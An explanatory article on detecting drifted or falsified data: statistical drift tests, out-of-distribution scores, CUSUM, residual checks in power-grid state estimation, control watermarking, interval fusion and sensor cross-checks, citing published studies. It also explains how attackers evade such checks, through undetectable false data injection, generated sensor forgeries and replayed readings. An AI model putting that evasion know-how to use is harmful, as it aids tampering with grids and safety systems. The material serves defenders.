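MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

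where each mean runs over pairs of different records. If similarity averages 0.8 within each batch but 0.7 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.2. To find out whether 0.2 is unusual, the software pools the records, splits them at random many times and recalculates the value for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that give at least 0.2. The calculation compares every pair of records, so doubling the data roughly quadruples the work.

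### Raw inputs or model outputs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from CIFAR-10. They left one set of images unchanged and altered another by adding noise, rotating or shifting images, removing examples of one class, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected, the number of images available to the test, and what the test compared, from raw pixels to the outputs of a trained classifier.

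The table shows how often four of the methods detected a change, averaged over all the simulated changes.

| Data compared and test used | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate KS tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's softmax outputs, separate KS tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Features from an untrained neural network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
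| A second classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the classifier's outputs worked best overall. A batch of outputs contains more information than a single one, whose confidence often gives no warning that the input is false. In the door example, a week of outputs with 99.8% confidence differs visibly from the usual 88%, although one such output would prove nothing. An engineer can add this test to an existing classifier without retraining it.

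However, many different inputs lead to the same output, so a fault that changes the temperatures without changing the outputs will pass the check. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

How the data are represented can matter more than which test is used. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests on software samples can give different results depending on how the samples are represented. The same is true of images altered to fool a classifier, because the alteration barely changes the distribution of any pixel. With 1,000 images, the test on classifier outputs detected such changes 83% of the time. When Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran the older experiments in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, KS tests on raw CIFAR-10 pixels never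 detected them.

Batches with only a few bad records remained hard to detect. When 10% of the images were altered, the best method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that checking records individually may work better in this case.

The tests also flagged harmless differences. One experiment used photographs of objects from one range of angles as the baseline and photographs from another range as the new data. The test correctly reported a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests even flagged a difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, apparently because people had written the sixes slightly differently. The proposed solution is to find the records that look most foreign, have someone label them correctly, and measure the model's accuracy on them. This requires far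 fewer labels than checking the whole batch, but it still requires someone who knows the correct labels.

With enough records, a two-sample test will find almost any difference between two batches, however small. Testing whether the batches are close enough for their purpose is often more useful, and *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) develops an MMD-based test for that. The user has to decide how much difference is acceptable, which requires knowing what the records are for.

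### A test on 137.5 million records

Pullu and colleagues first checked their software against *Failing Loudly* and came within 3 to 5 percentage points of its results on average. They then took a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and added an artificial label column. To create a known change, they altered the rule that generated the label in some later rows and left every other column alone. They divided the table into 50 blocks and compared each block with a fixed baseline.

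Separate KS tests flagged every block, whether or not it had changed. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to identifier-like columns combined with the way they sampled the rows. A store that left the record number in its table would have a similar problem, since this week's numbers never overlap with last year's. Standard MMD on a small sample also flagged nearly every block.

A faster approximation of MMD, run on whole blocks, did much better. When the change was strong, altering about a quarter of the labels in a fully affected block, the method flagged 80.4% of the changed blocks and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. It failed when the change altered about 1.4% of the labels. Its detection rate averaged 40.2% over all the scenarios, half the rate for strong changes, so it must have caught essentially none of the weak ones.

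The 3.2% is probably a little optimistic, because some of the unchanged blocks counted towards it were also used to set the alarm threshold. The other tests, however, would have failed even with different thresholds, because their statistics had almost no correlation with the size of the change.

The same paper tested artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and labels changes while the inputs keep the same distribution. The tests that compare whole records detected the change in all five families of streams. Separate KS tests missed it entirely in two of the families, even though they were run on the labels as well as the inputs. The comparison counted only detections, so a test that always raised an alarm would also have scored 100%.

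### Scoring one record at a time

An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the baseline a single input is. The simplest uses the classifier's own confidence:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

where p_k(x) is the softmax probability of class k. This *maximum softmax* score inherits the weaknesses of softmax, so it can't tell the logit pair (2, 0) from (−98, −100).

The *energy* score keeps the information that softmax discards:

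E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

A high energy marks an input as unfamiliar. The first pair has an energy of −2.1 and the second has 97.9, so the score separates them easily. But it doesn't help with the faulty door sensor. At 6 °C the logits are (2, 0), with an energy of −2.1, and at 10 °C they are (6, 0), with an energy of −6.0. The score therefore rates the 10 °C input, which is outside the training range, as more familiar than the ordinary input at 6 °C.

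*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input lies from the training examples, allowing for their spread and correlations. Let h be the input's features, which may be the raw columns or the values in an inner layer of a network, and let μ_k be the average features of class k. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the features,

D²(x) = min over k of (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

If readings with the door open average 6 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a reading of 10 °C is eight standard deviations above the average, so the check flags it.

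With more than one column, the distance also reflects how the columns vary together. Suppose temperature and compressor power have a correlation of 0.8, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. A high temperature with high compressor power, (2, 2), has D² = 4.4. The same temperature with low compressor power, (2, −2), has D² = 40. A range check treats the two records alike, since each value is two standard deviations from its average.

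*Reconstruction error* relies on an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input and then tries to restore it. With E as the compressing part and D as the restoring part, the score is

r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

An autoencoder trained only on normal records should reconstruct unusual ones badly. The simplest version, a linear autoencoder, can compress temperature and compressor power into one number. It reconstructs (2, 2) perfectly because the two values follow their usual relation, while (2, −2) has a squared error of 8. But it also reconstructs (20, 20) perfectly, although that record is ten times as far from the average as (2, 2) and Mahalanobis distance would flag it.

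### Near and distant foreign inputs

Researchers compare such scores on standard benchmarks such as OpenOOD, which sorts foreign image collections into *near* ones, which resemble the training data, and *far* ones. *MahaVar* (2026) follows OpenOOD's protocol. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it lists CIFAR-100 as a near collection and handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as far ones.

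The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random foreign input gets a more anomalous score than a random genuine one, so random guessing scores 50%. A second measure, FPR95, is the error rate on one group when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other correctly. Papers differ over which group they count as positive, so a "false positive" can be either a false alarm or a missed foreign input.

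*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives the following results for a detector based on a model that links images with text.

| Training data | Foreign data | Type | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO photographs | Near | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 99.97% | 0.01% |
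| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 100% | 0% |

The detector is almost perfect on digits, but a mean over all the foreign collections would hide its much weaker results on similar photographs. Older scoring methods show the same gap. In *RankOOD*'s (2025) comparison, maximum softmax averages 54.8% on near collections and 35.4% on far ones, and Mahalanobis distance averages 79.1% and 61.7%. Lower is better, and the figures appear to be FPR95.

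No score performs best on every network. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), a revised Mahalanobis score reaches an average AUROC of 88.2% on one ImageNet network, compared with 57.4% for the energy score. On another ImageNet network, the energy score does better, with 82.9% against 72.0%. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the scores will rank on a different network.

The same paper attributes an inflated gain in detection to detectors recognizing which dataset an image came from. Image collections can differ in cropping, resolution or compression as well as in content, and a detector that picks up those differences will score well without recognizing new content. A false temperature from the store's own sensor lacks such differences because it arrives in the same format and from the same device as the real readings.

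The methods reviewed by Gopinath and colleagues also vary in speed, from checks that take less than a millisecond to ones that slow the model substantially. One method monitors the safety condition directly, because an unfamiliar input may not cause a violation. For the store, that would mean estimating whether the goods are too warm, regardless of whether the reading is unusual.

### When the baseline drifts with the sensor

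So far the baseline has been sound. Suppose instead that the store's true temperature is constant but its sensor drifts upwards by 0.02 °C a day. Daily readings have random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the software raises an alarm when a reading is more than 1.5 °C from the baseline.

Many systems use a moving baseline, such as the mean of the previous 30 days, because it adapts to changing conditions. The readings in that window are 1 to 30 days old, or 15.5 days on average. If a sensor drifts by 0.02 °C per day, the average gap between a new reading and the baseline settles at 0.02 × 15.5 = 0.31 °C. After a year the sensor is wrong by 7.3 °C, but the average gap is still 0.31 °C.

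Noise will push a few readings over the limit. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the drifting sensor sets off three or four alarms a year, compared with about one for an accurate sensor. Each looks like an isolated false alarm, and the next day's reading usually seems normal.

A moving baseline does flag sudden faults, but only temporarily. If a sensor's readings jump by 3 °C, the gap between them and the baseline starts at 3 °C and shrinks by 0.1 °C a day as faulty readings enter the window. The gap falls to the alarm limit after 15 days and to zero after 30, so the alarms stop even though the sensor is still off by 3 °C.

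With a fixed reference, such as the mean from the month after the last calibration, the gap equals the accumulated error. The average gap reaches 1.5 °C on day 75. Noise will probably trigger an alarm well before then, with a 50% chance by about day 37, but an operator may dismiss the first alarm.

#### Adding up small differences

The *cumulative-sum* test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, finds small persistent errors sooner because it keeps a running total. For readings that are too high,

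S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k)

where x_t is today's reading, μ₀ is the fixed reference and k is an allowance for noise. The total starts at zero and grows when readings exceed the reference by more than k. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a limit h. A second total, with the signs reversed, covers readings that are too low.

A common design sets k to half the noise's standard deviation and h to five times it, which here gives 0.25 °C and 2.5 °C. Ignoring noise, the drift first exceeds 0.25 °C on day 13 and adds 0.01 °C to the total. Each later day adds 0.02 °C more than the day before, so the total after n days of growth is 0.01n² °C. It passes 2.5 °C on day 28, after 16 days of growth.

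| Check | Alarm, leaving noise aside | Error at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C limit, trailing 30-day mean | Never | 7.3 °C after a year |
| 1.5 °C limit, fixed reference | Day 75 | 1.5 °C |
| CUSUM, fixed reference | Day 28 | 0.56 °C |

The CUSUM raises the alarm earlier even though it gives fewer false alarms. With a sound sensor, the CUSUM for high readings gives a false alarm about once in 940 days, compared with about once in 740 for the upper 1.5 °C limit. Both figures assume independent noise and a correct reference. If a warm spell raises readings for several days, the CUSUM will add up the increases just as it would drift.

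CUSUM works well only with the fixed reference. Against the trailing mean, the average gap of 0.31 °C exceeds the allowance by only 0.06 °C, so the total grows slowly. At a drift of 0.016 °C a day or less, the average gap does not exceed the allowance.

#### What a fixed reference costs

Suppose the owner raises the store's set point by 1 °C because the stock has changed. The readings are correct, but each adds 0.75 to the CUSUM, which passes its limit on the fourth day. The alarms will continue until someone updates the reference. Seasonal changes cause the same problem more slowly, since a reference from January may be wrong for July even if every sensor works correctly.

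Updating the reference automatically after a few alarms would stop the alarms from repeating, but it would also build drift into the reference, just as the trailing mean does. A drifting sensor and a store warming at the same rate can produce the same readings, so changing the reference requires other evidence, such as a logged change to the set point or a fresh calibration. It also makes sense to keep the old references so that someone can compare today's readings with last year's as well as last month's.

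A moving baseline is still useful for finding abrupt changes when normal conditions vary. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), used with a moving baseline, found every change in three of the four families of artificial streams that Pullu and colleagues plotted. An engineer can run a moving baseline to detect abrupt changes alongside a fixed one to detect gradual drift.

### When the model learns the drift

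Sensor drift does more damage when the model also trains on the readings. Kabashkin (2025), in *Federated Unlearning Framework for Digital Twin–Based Aviation Health Monitoring Under Sensor Drift*, simulated this for a fleet of aircraft that jointly train a fault detector through *federated learning*. Each aircraft trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them. The server never receives the readings, so it can't check them directly.

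From round 21 of training, the pressure sensors on one simulated aircraft began to drift, eventually reading 15% too high. The change was too slow and steady for the local checks to catch. By round 40, the shared model was missing hydraulic faults on every aircraft, and its recall for them had fallen from 91.1% to 78.3%. It had learned to treat slightly raised pressures as normal, which masked early signs of failure.

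Unusual model updates and a maintenance report confirming the faulty calibration triggered the system's alert around round 50. The server then used *federated unlearning*, which removes one participant's influence from a trained model. It discarded that aircraft's updates from rounds 21 to 49 and recomputed the average. Recall rose to 89.6%, recovering most of the loss.

Kabashkin also compared prevention with repair when six of 30 participants supplied several kinds of corrupted data. With ordinary averaging, recall fell from 90.4% to 75.5%. Two averaging rules designed to resist unusual updates kept it at 82.1% and 80.5%. Removing the six participants' updates afterwards raised it to 87.6%, and retraining with only the other 24 participants raised it to 90.2%. The repair methods had an advantage because they were given a list of the corrupted participants.

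These results come from simulated data, and one set of figures is inconsistent. The fall in recall implies that the share of missed faults rose from 8.9% to 21.7%, an increase of about 144%, but the paper reports a 34% rise in missed faults. The mechanism is still credible and is the same as in the trailing mean.

### Readings made to look normal

Someone who falsifies data may try to evade detection, whereas sensor drift is unintentional. Software can learn the patterns in past readings and generate false readings that fit those patterns. A check based on the same patterns will tend to accept them.

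In *Deceptive Skies*, Uludag, Veksler and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of detector on recorded data from a drone's motion sensors. One was trained on both normal flights and known attacks, and it classified the original test data with 100% accuracy. The other, an autoencoder trained only on normal flights, reached 97.3%. When the researchers replaced one sensor's readings with generated ones, the detectors missed nearly 80% of the cases on average.

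The perfect score on known attacks was therefore a poor predictor of performance on new ones. The autoencoder scored lower on known attacks but was better at detecting most falsifications that involved several sensors. Uludag and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder having learned only what normal flight looks like, while the other detector had also learned what particular attacks look like.

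False readings were generally easier to detect when they covered several sensors and had been generated separately, because they didn't agree with one another. Generating them together made them more consistent and harder to detect, but didn't always defeat the defence. For one pair of sensors, the share of false readings that got past the autoencoder rose from about 5% to 23%.

The researchers suggest adding generated data to the detector's training and making it rely less on any one sensor. They didn't test either remedy, and a detector trained on current forgeries may miss new kinds, as the first one did. They also warn that false data could corrupt a detector that continues to learn in use. Freezing the baseline between reviews would prevent this but cause more false alarms when conditions change.

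The study used one drone dataset and two fairly simple detectors, so its figures may not apply to other systems. But even a stronger detector trained on the same readings could not tell a perfect imitation from real readings. A defender gains more from a measurement that the forger cannot observe or alter, because the forger has no way to make the false readings agree with it.

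## Checking readings against physical laws and independent measurements

A forger who has studied one sensor can imitate its readings, but other instruments may respond to the same events. Physical laws link the quantities these instruments measure. If a car's wheels speed up, its satellite position should change faster, and if a cold store's compressor stops, the air inside should warm. An engineer who knows the relevant law can test whether a set of readings could all be true at once, without knowing the true value of any of them.

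### The residual test

Suppose three meters measure an unknown quantity x. By a known law, the first two should read x and the third 2x. The true x is 10, so perfect readings would be 10, 10 and 20. The operator doesn't know this and estimates x from the readings z₁, z₂ and z₃ by least squares, which means choosing the x that minimizes

(z₁ − x)² + (z₂ − x)² + (z₃ − 2x)²

The solution is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6. If the first meter wrongly reads 13, the estimate is (13 + 10 + 40)/6 = 10.5. The meters should then read 10.5, 10.5 and 21, so the residuals are 2.5, −0.5 and −1. The residual vector has length √(2.5² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 2.74.

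Working meters also leave a residual because their readings are noisy. If the meters' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, working meters give a residual longer than 2.45 only 5% of the time. An alarm set at that length catches the false reading of 13, but it may not catch other errors.

| Readings | What is wrong | Estimate of x | Residual length | Alarm at 2.45 |
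|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 20) | Nothing | 10 | 0 | No |
| (13, 10, 20) | First meter 3 too high | 10.5 | 2.74 | Yes |
| (10, 10, 23) | Third meter 3 too high | 11 | 1.73 | No |
| (13, 13, 20) | First two meters 3 too high | 11 | 3.46 | Yes |
| (13, 13, 26) | All three meters, in proportion | 13 | 0 | No |

An error of 3 in the third meter does more harm than the same error in the first, but it does not trigger an alarm. The third meter has twice the weight in the estimate, so its false reading pulls the estimate closer to it and shrinks the residual.

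After an alarm, operators need to find the bad meter. A traditional method divides each meter's residual by its normal spread, removes the meter with the largest result and repeats the test. For the readings (13, 10, 20), this removes the first meter, and the other two both give x = 10. For (13, 13, 20), it removes the third meter, which is the only correct one, and the two faulty meters pass the repeated test because both read 13.

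The three readings in the last row obey the law exactly, so there is nothing to remove, but they describe a system in which x is 13.

### False data in a power grid

Electricity control centres use the same test on a much larger scale. They estimate the state of the grid from meter readings, using the model

z = Hx + e

where z holds the readings, x the unknown state, e the meter errors, and H the relations between them. H depends on which lines are connected and on their electrical properties. In the three-meter example, H is the column (1, 1, 2). The software computes the best estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if the length of z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold.

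Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, extended a result they had first published in 2009. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. If the original readings passed, the false ones pass too, and c can be as large as the attacker likes. Genuine noise survives as well. Readings of (10.2, 9.9, 20.1) become (13.2, 12.9, 26.1), and the residual length is 0.21 both times, so a search for suspiciously tidy data would find nothing.

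Earlier methods for handling errors in several meters at once can also miss an attack because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they all first use the length of the residual to decide whether anything is wrong.

The attacker must know H, which is normally available only in the control centre and changes with maintenance and outages. The attacker must also be able to alter enough meters, or their readings on the way to the control centre. In the three-meter example, that means all three, since every entry of (c, c, 2c) is non-zero.

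Even in a large grid, an attacker can introduce an undetected error by changing very few meter readings. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test grids, the largest with 300 junctions and 1,122 meter readings. In every grid they tried, changing four meters was enough to cause some undetected error. Putting a chosen error into one unknown while leaving the others unchanged typically required changing about ten meters, and always fewer than 40. Few meters are needed because each one responds only to nearby conditions. For example, a junction at the end of a single line affects only its own power balance, its neighbour's, and the flow at the two ends of the line. If an attacker changes those four readings in proportion, they look like a small change in that part of the grid and remain consistent with every other reading.

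These figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to control. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters could introduce an undetected error about 60% of the time in the 300-junction grid and about 10% of the time in a 118-junction grid.

An attacker who controls too few meters for a fully consistent attack can still exploit the tolerance for noise. In the three-meter example, if the other two readings were exact, someone who controls only the third meter could raise its reading by 4.2 before the residual reached 2.45, shifting the estimate by 1.4. This error is limited, whereas a fully consistent attack can shift the estimate by any amount.

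The study used a linear approximation of power flow, which Liu and colleagues warn becomes inaccurate for large grids. They also note that experienced operators might notice something odd. The simulations therefore don't establish how easily someone could deceive operators in a real control room. The algebra is exact, though, and applies to any residual test on a linear model, whether the model describes a power grid or three thermometers.

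### Limiting what an attacker can reach or know

One defense is to protect some meters from tampering. In the three-meter example, protecting the second meter is enough, because its entry in (c, c, 2c) must then be zero, which forces c to be zero. Bobba and colleagues proved in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010) that, in general, protecting a set of basic measurements, meaning readings that would determine the whole state by themselves, is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. For the largest test grid, this means protecting roughly 300 of the 1,122 readings. Operators can also verify some of the unknowns by independent means. Signing the readings helps against tampering in transit, but not against tampering with the meter itself.

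Another defence is to change H so that the attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. Some grids have devices that can alter a line's reactance, which affects how much power flows along it. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) gives the usual maximum change as 20% to 50%. Its defence depends on encrypting the commands to the devices and changing the settings faster than an attacker can learn them.

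The three-meter example also shows why changing the system may not help. Suppose the operator alters it so that the third meter should read 2.5x. The true readings are now (10, 10, 25). An attacker who still adds (3, 3, 6) produces (13, 13, 31), which gives a false estimate of 12.5 and a residual of only 0.74. This residual is well below the alarm level, although it would stand out if the meters were ten times more precise. A change can expose the old attack only if it alters the proportions between readings, so raising all three relations by 10% would leave no extra residual.

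Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, make the same objection to choosing the changes at random. They give criteria for changes that do expose false data, but find that such changes can noticeably raise the cost of running the grid.

The defence can look almost free if the grid wasn't running as efficiently as it could beforehand. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) cites a test on a 14-junction grid in which changing the reactances of five lines by up to 20% reduced power losses from 3.51 to 3.35 MW, so the original settings can't have been the most efficient. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) uses a stricter comparison, in which the operator has already chosen the reactances that minimize cost. A change made for security then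 can't lower the cost and will usually raise it. The stricter comparison is the better guide for an operator who already uses reactance-adjusting devices for efficiency.

Attackers may not need inside knowledge of H either. According to *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024), they can learn about the grid by monitoring its measurements over time. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who do this. A detector trained on the same measurements has no advantage over them, so the paper also constrains the detector with the layout of the grid, in particular its closed loops. This helps as long as the attacker can't infer the whole layout from the readings.

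### Adding a known signal to the controls

Some attackers record a plant's sensor readings during normal operation, then play them back while they interfere with the plant, which requires no calculation. In the abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, control engineer Bruno Sinopoli compares this to intruders who replay old footage to a security camera. The recorded readings are genuine, so they agree with one another and with the plant's usual behaviour.

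Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence in 2009. The controller adds a small random signal to its normal commands:

u = u* + Δu

Here u* is the command that would control the plant best and Δu is the random addition, which only the controller has access to. The plant responds to the addition, so live readings contain a trace of it. A recording instead contains traces of the signal that was added when it was made. The control software predicts each reading from the commands it has just sent, then adds up the squared residuals over a recent window, scaled for normal noise. A large total suggests that the readings don't come from the plant as it is now.

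Suppose the store's controller randomly nudges the compressor up or down every hour, and each nudge shifts the next reading up or down by 0.2 °C. The readings also have independent noise of 0.5 °C, which hides the response in any single reading. The software can multiply each reading's deviation from normal by +1 or −1, according to the direction expected, and average the results. The average is 0.2 °C for live readings and zero for replayed ones. If the software flags any batch of 100 readings that averages below 0.1 °C, it detects about 97% of replays and gives a false alarm for about 2% of live batches. Collecting 100 readings takes just over four days, and goods can spoil sooner. Larger nudges would shorten the wait but make the temperature less steady.

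Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, prove that this scheme fails if an attacker can work out the added signal exactly and imitate the plant's response to it. To do this, the attacker must observe the commands as well as the readings and learn how the plant behaves. They propose using several added signals instead of one. The original scheme is still useful against simple replays, but keeping the added signal secret depends on keeping the commands private.

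The added signal tests whether a reading is live, not whether it is accurate. A thermometer stuck at 4.1 °C fails because it doesn't respond to the signal. One that reads 3 °C too low responds normally and passes, as does the one beside the vent.

### Interval fusion

Engineers who lack a detailed model of the plant may still have several sensors that measure the same quantity, each with a maximum error stated by its manufacturer. Each reading, plus or minus that error, gives an interval that contains the true value unless the sensor is faulty.

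*Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule for combining such intervals. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The *fusion interval* is the smallest interval that contains every point lying in at least n − f of them. For example, suppose three sensors, at most one of them faulty, give the intervals [9, 11], [10, 12] and [18, 20]. The points that lie in at least two intervals run from 10 to 11, so the fusion interval is [10, 11]. The third sensor's interval doesn't touch it, so the third sensor is faulty.

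The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it relies completely on the limit f. Suppose the true value is 10.5 and two compromised sensors give coordinated false intervals, [18, 20] and [19, 21]. The fusion interval becomes [19, 20], and the rule marks the correct sensor, which gives [9, 11], as faulty. In general, correct sensors must outnumber faulty ones, so three sensors can tolerate one faulty sensor and five can tolerate two.

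Even a single false sensor can shift the fusion interval. If the third sensor reports [11, 13] instead of [18, 20], its interval overlaps the second sensor's from 11 to 12. The fusion interval grows to [10, 12], and its midpoint moves from 10.5 to 11. The check does not flag the false sensor because its interval overlaps the fusion interval. The harm is limited, though, because the fusion interval still contains the true value.

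A satellite receiver may give bad positions in a tunnel and recover on the other side, so an operator who permanently excluded it for this brief fault would lose a good sensor. Park and colleagues therefore allow each sensor a certain number of faulty readings in a given period. If two sensors' intervals don't overlap, at least one of the readings is wrong. Suppose each sensor may be wrong at most once in any three readings. If the two disagree three times in a row, at least three of their readings are faulty, but their combined allowance is two, so at least one sensor has exceeded its allowance.

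With correct allowances, this method never raises a false alarm. But it misses attacks that look like ordinary brief faults, a problem Park and colleagues leave to future work. It can also be slow to detect drift. Two store thermometers accurate to ±0.5 °C contradict each other only when their readings differ by more than 1 °C. If one drifts by 0.02 °C a day, reaching that difference takes 50 days without noise.

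Sensors can give matching false readings without anyone coordinating them. A heater placed near two thermometers, for example, will raise both readings. *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS* (Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples of outside interference, including laser pulses that made a vehicle's lidar, a laser distance sensor, detect walls that didn't exist. It also describes power-grid instruments that take their time from satellite signals. These instruments could serve as an independent check on other meters, but false satellite signals can disturb the timing of several at once. When counting sensors for interval fusion, an engineer should therefore count those that share a clock, a power supply or a calibration as one sensor for any fault in the shared part.

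### Experiments on phones

Sound can disturb a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation through the movement of a tiny vibrating mass. A magnet can disturb the phone's magnetometer, which measures the surrounding magnetic field. Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2020), in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, compared two ways of detecting such interference. One was a classifier trained on a single sensor's readings, and the other checked the two sensors against each other.

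The cross-check uses the fact that, if the surrounding field is constant, any change in the field measured by a rotating phone comes from the rotation. If ω is the rotation from the gyroscope and B the field from the magnetometer,

dB/dt = −ω × B

When someone turns a phone that is lying flat through 90° in a second, the horizontal part of the magnetic field that its magnetometer measures should also turn through 90° relative to the phone. If the gyroscope registers the turn but the measured field doesn't change direction, one of the sensors is wrong. Each sensor is resistant to the kind of interference that affects the other, so a sound that disturbs the gyroscope doesn't affect the magnetometer.

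The researchers collected 500 normal recordings from each phone, made while it lay still, sat in a pocket, or moved with someone walking, running or shaking it. They also collected 500 recordings with sound interference and 500 with magnetic interference. The table shows the share of cases each method classified correctly.

| Method and device | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single sensor, trained on normal and disturbed readings, two phones in live use | 97.6–99.1% |
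| Cross-check, the same two phones in live use | 97.0–99.0% |
| Cross-check, small networked sensor device in live use | 95.7% |
| Cross-check, iPhone SE, recorded data | 74.4% |
| Single gyroscope, trained on normal readings only, three phones, recorded data | 99.2%, 75.5% and 71.7% |

On familiar interference, the cross-check was no more accurate than the trained classifier. Its advantage is in catching false readings that look normal, such as an old gyroscope recording replayed by an attacker. A single-sensor check would find nothing wrong with the recording, but it probably won't match the current magnetic field. The live tests used sound and magnetic interference, so their results are only indirect evidence for this advantage.

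The equation also misses some false readings. If the phone turns around an axis parallel to the magnetic field, both sides of the equation are zero, so a false rotation about that axis goes unnoticed. A constant error in the magnetometer also goes unnoticed while the phone lies still. A third sensor could catch some of these errors.

When Tharayil and colleagues first ran the classifier live on a phone, it gave many false alarms and missed many attacks, even though it had correctly classified 98.9% of the data recorded on that phone. The classifier had reduced the three axes of rotation to a single overall strength, which didn't separate interference from ordinary movement. Using each axis separately fixed the problem, but the remaining false alarms might still annoy users. A check that runs once a second and wrongly flags 2% of normal seconds gives 72 false alarms an hour.

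### Learning the relations from data

The relation between two sensors can be learned from data when no formula is available. In *Safety Envelope for Security*, Tiwari, Dutertre and colleagues (2014) learned such relations for a robot vehicle from about 800 seconds of normal driving. Their software found weighted sums of readings that hardly varied and recorded each sum's range. Together the ranges form a *safety envelope*, and readings outside it raise an alarm.

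For example, the satellite receiver and the wheels both give a speed. In one type of driving, the software found that

−0.53 × satellite speed + 0.85 × wheel speed

stayed between −0.05 and 0.04. If both speeds were accurate they would be equal, but here the wheel speed was only about 62% of the satellite speed. The method captures how the sensors actually behave, including errors that nobody has modelled. This makes it practical, but the envelope, like any baseline, also absorbs errors present during training.

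The researchers then added fixed errors to recordings from other drives.

| False reading | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | About 8 m | About 0.8 m |
| Wheel speed | 1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| Acceleration, motion sensor | 10 m/s², with low confidence | 5 m/s² |
| Rotation, motion sensor | None | 100 radians/s |

The 100 radians per second in the last row is about 16 full turns every second. The motion sensor was so noisy that the software could find no tight relation for its rotation readings and mostly ignored them. Averaging over half a second instead of a tenth smoothed out enough noise for the software to detect a false rotation of 5 radians per second. Noise in one sensor can therefore hide large errors in that sensor, even if the other instruments are good.

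The software compared speeds, so the 8 m result probably depended on the sudden jump in position when the false data began. If someone introduced the same 8 m evenly over 200 seconds, the satellite-derived speed would be wrong by only 0.04 m/s. Tiwari and colleagues expected comparisons over longer periods to catch such slow errors, but say they didn't create suitable attacks to test this.

The basic version gave no false alarms on the test drives. A single envelope for all types of driving missed every false position and gave false alarms. The researchers expect many false alarms if the robot trains on a road and then drives on sand. A baseline of past readings has the same problem, although a relation between two sensors usually holds under more changes than the readings do. For example, a robot can drive faster than it ever did in training without changing the ratio between its two speeds.

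### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that the left sensor read about 21° too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair.

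A control function called MCAS took its input from that sensor alone. When the angle of attack seemed dangerously high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down. On this flight it did so repeatedly, while the pilots tried to bring the nose back up. The accident is evidence of what can happen when an automatic system acts on one plausible input, but not of how learned models fail, because MCAS was conventional software with fixed rules.

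The aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 21°, too much to explain even if each had been allowed an error of ±5°. A range check on the left sensor would not have been a safe remedy, because it could have rejected correct readings at high angles of attack, the situation MCAS was designed for. The aircraft's software included a warning for such a disagreement, but Boeing had mistakenly made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which this one lacked.

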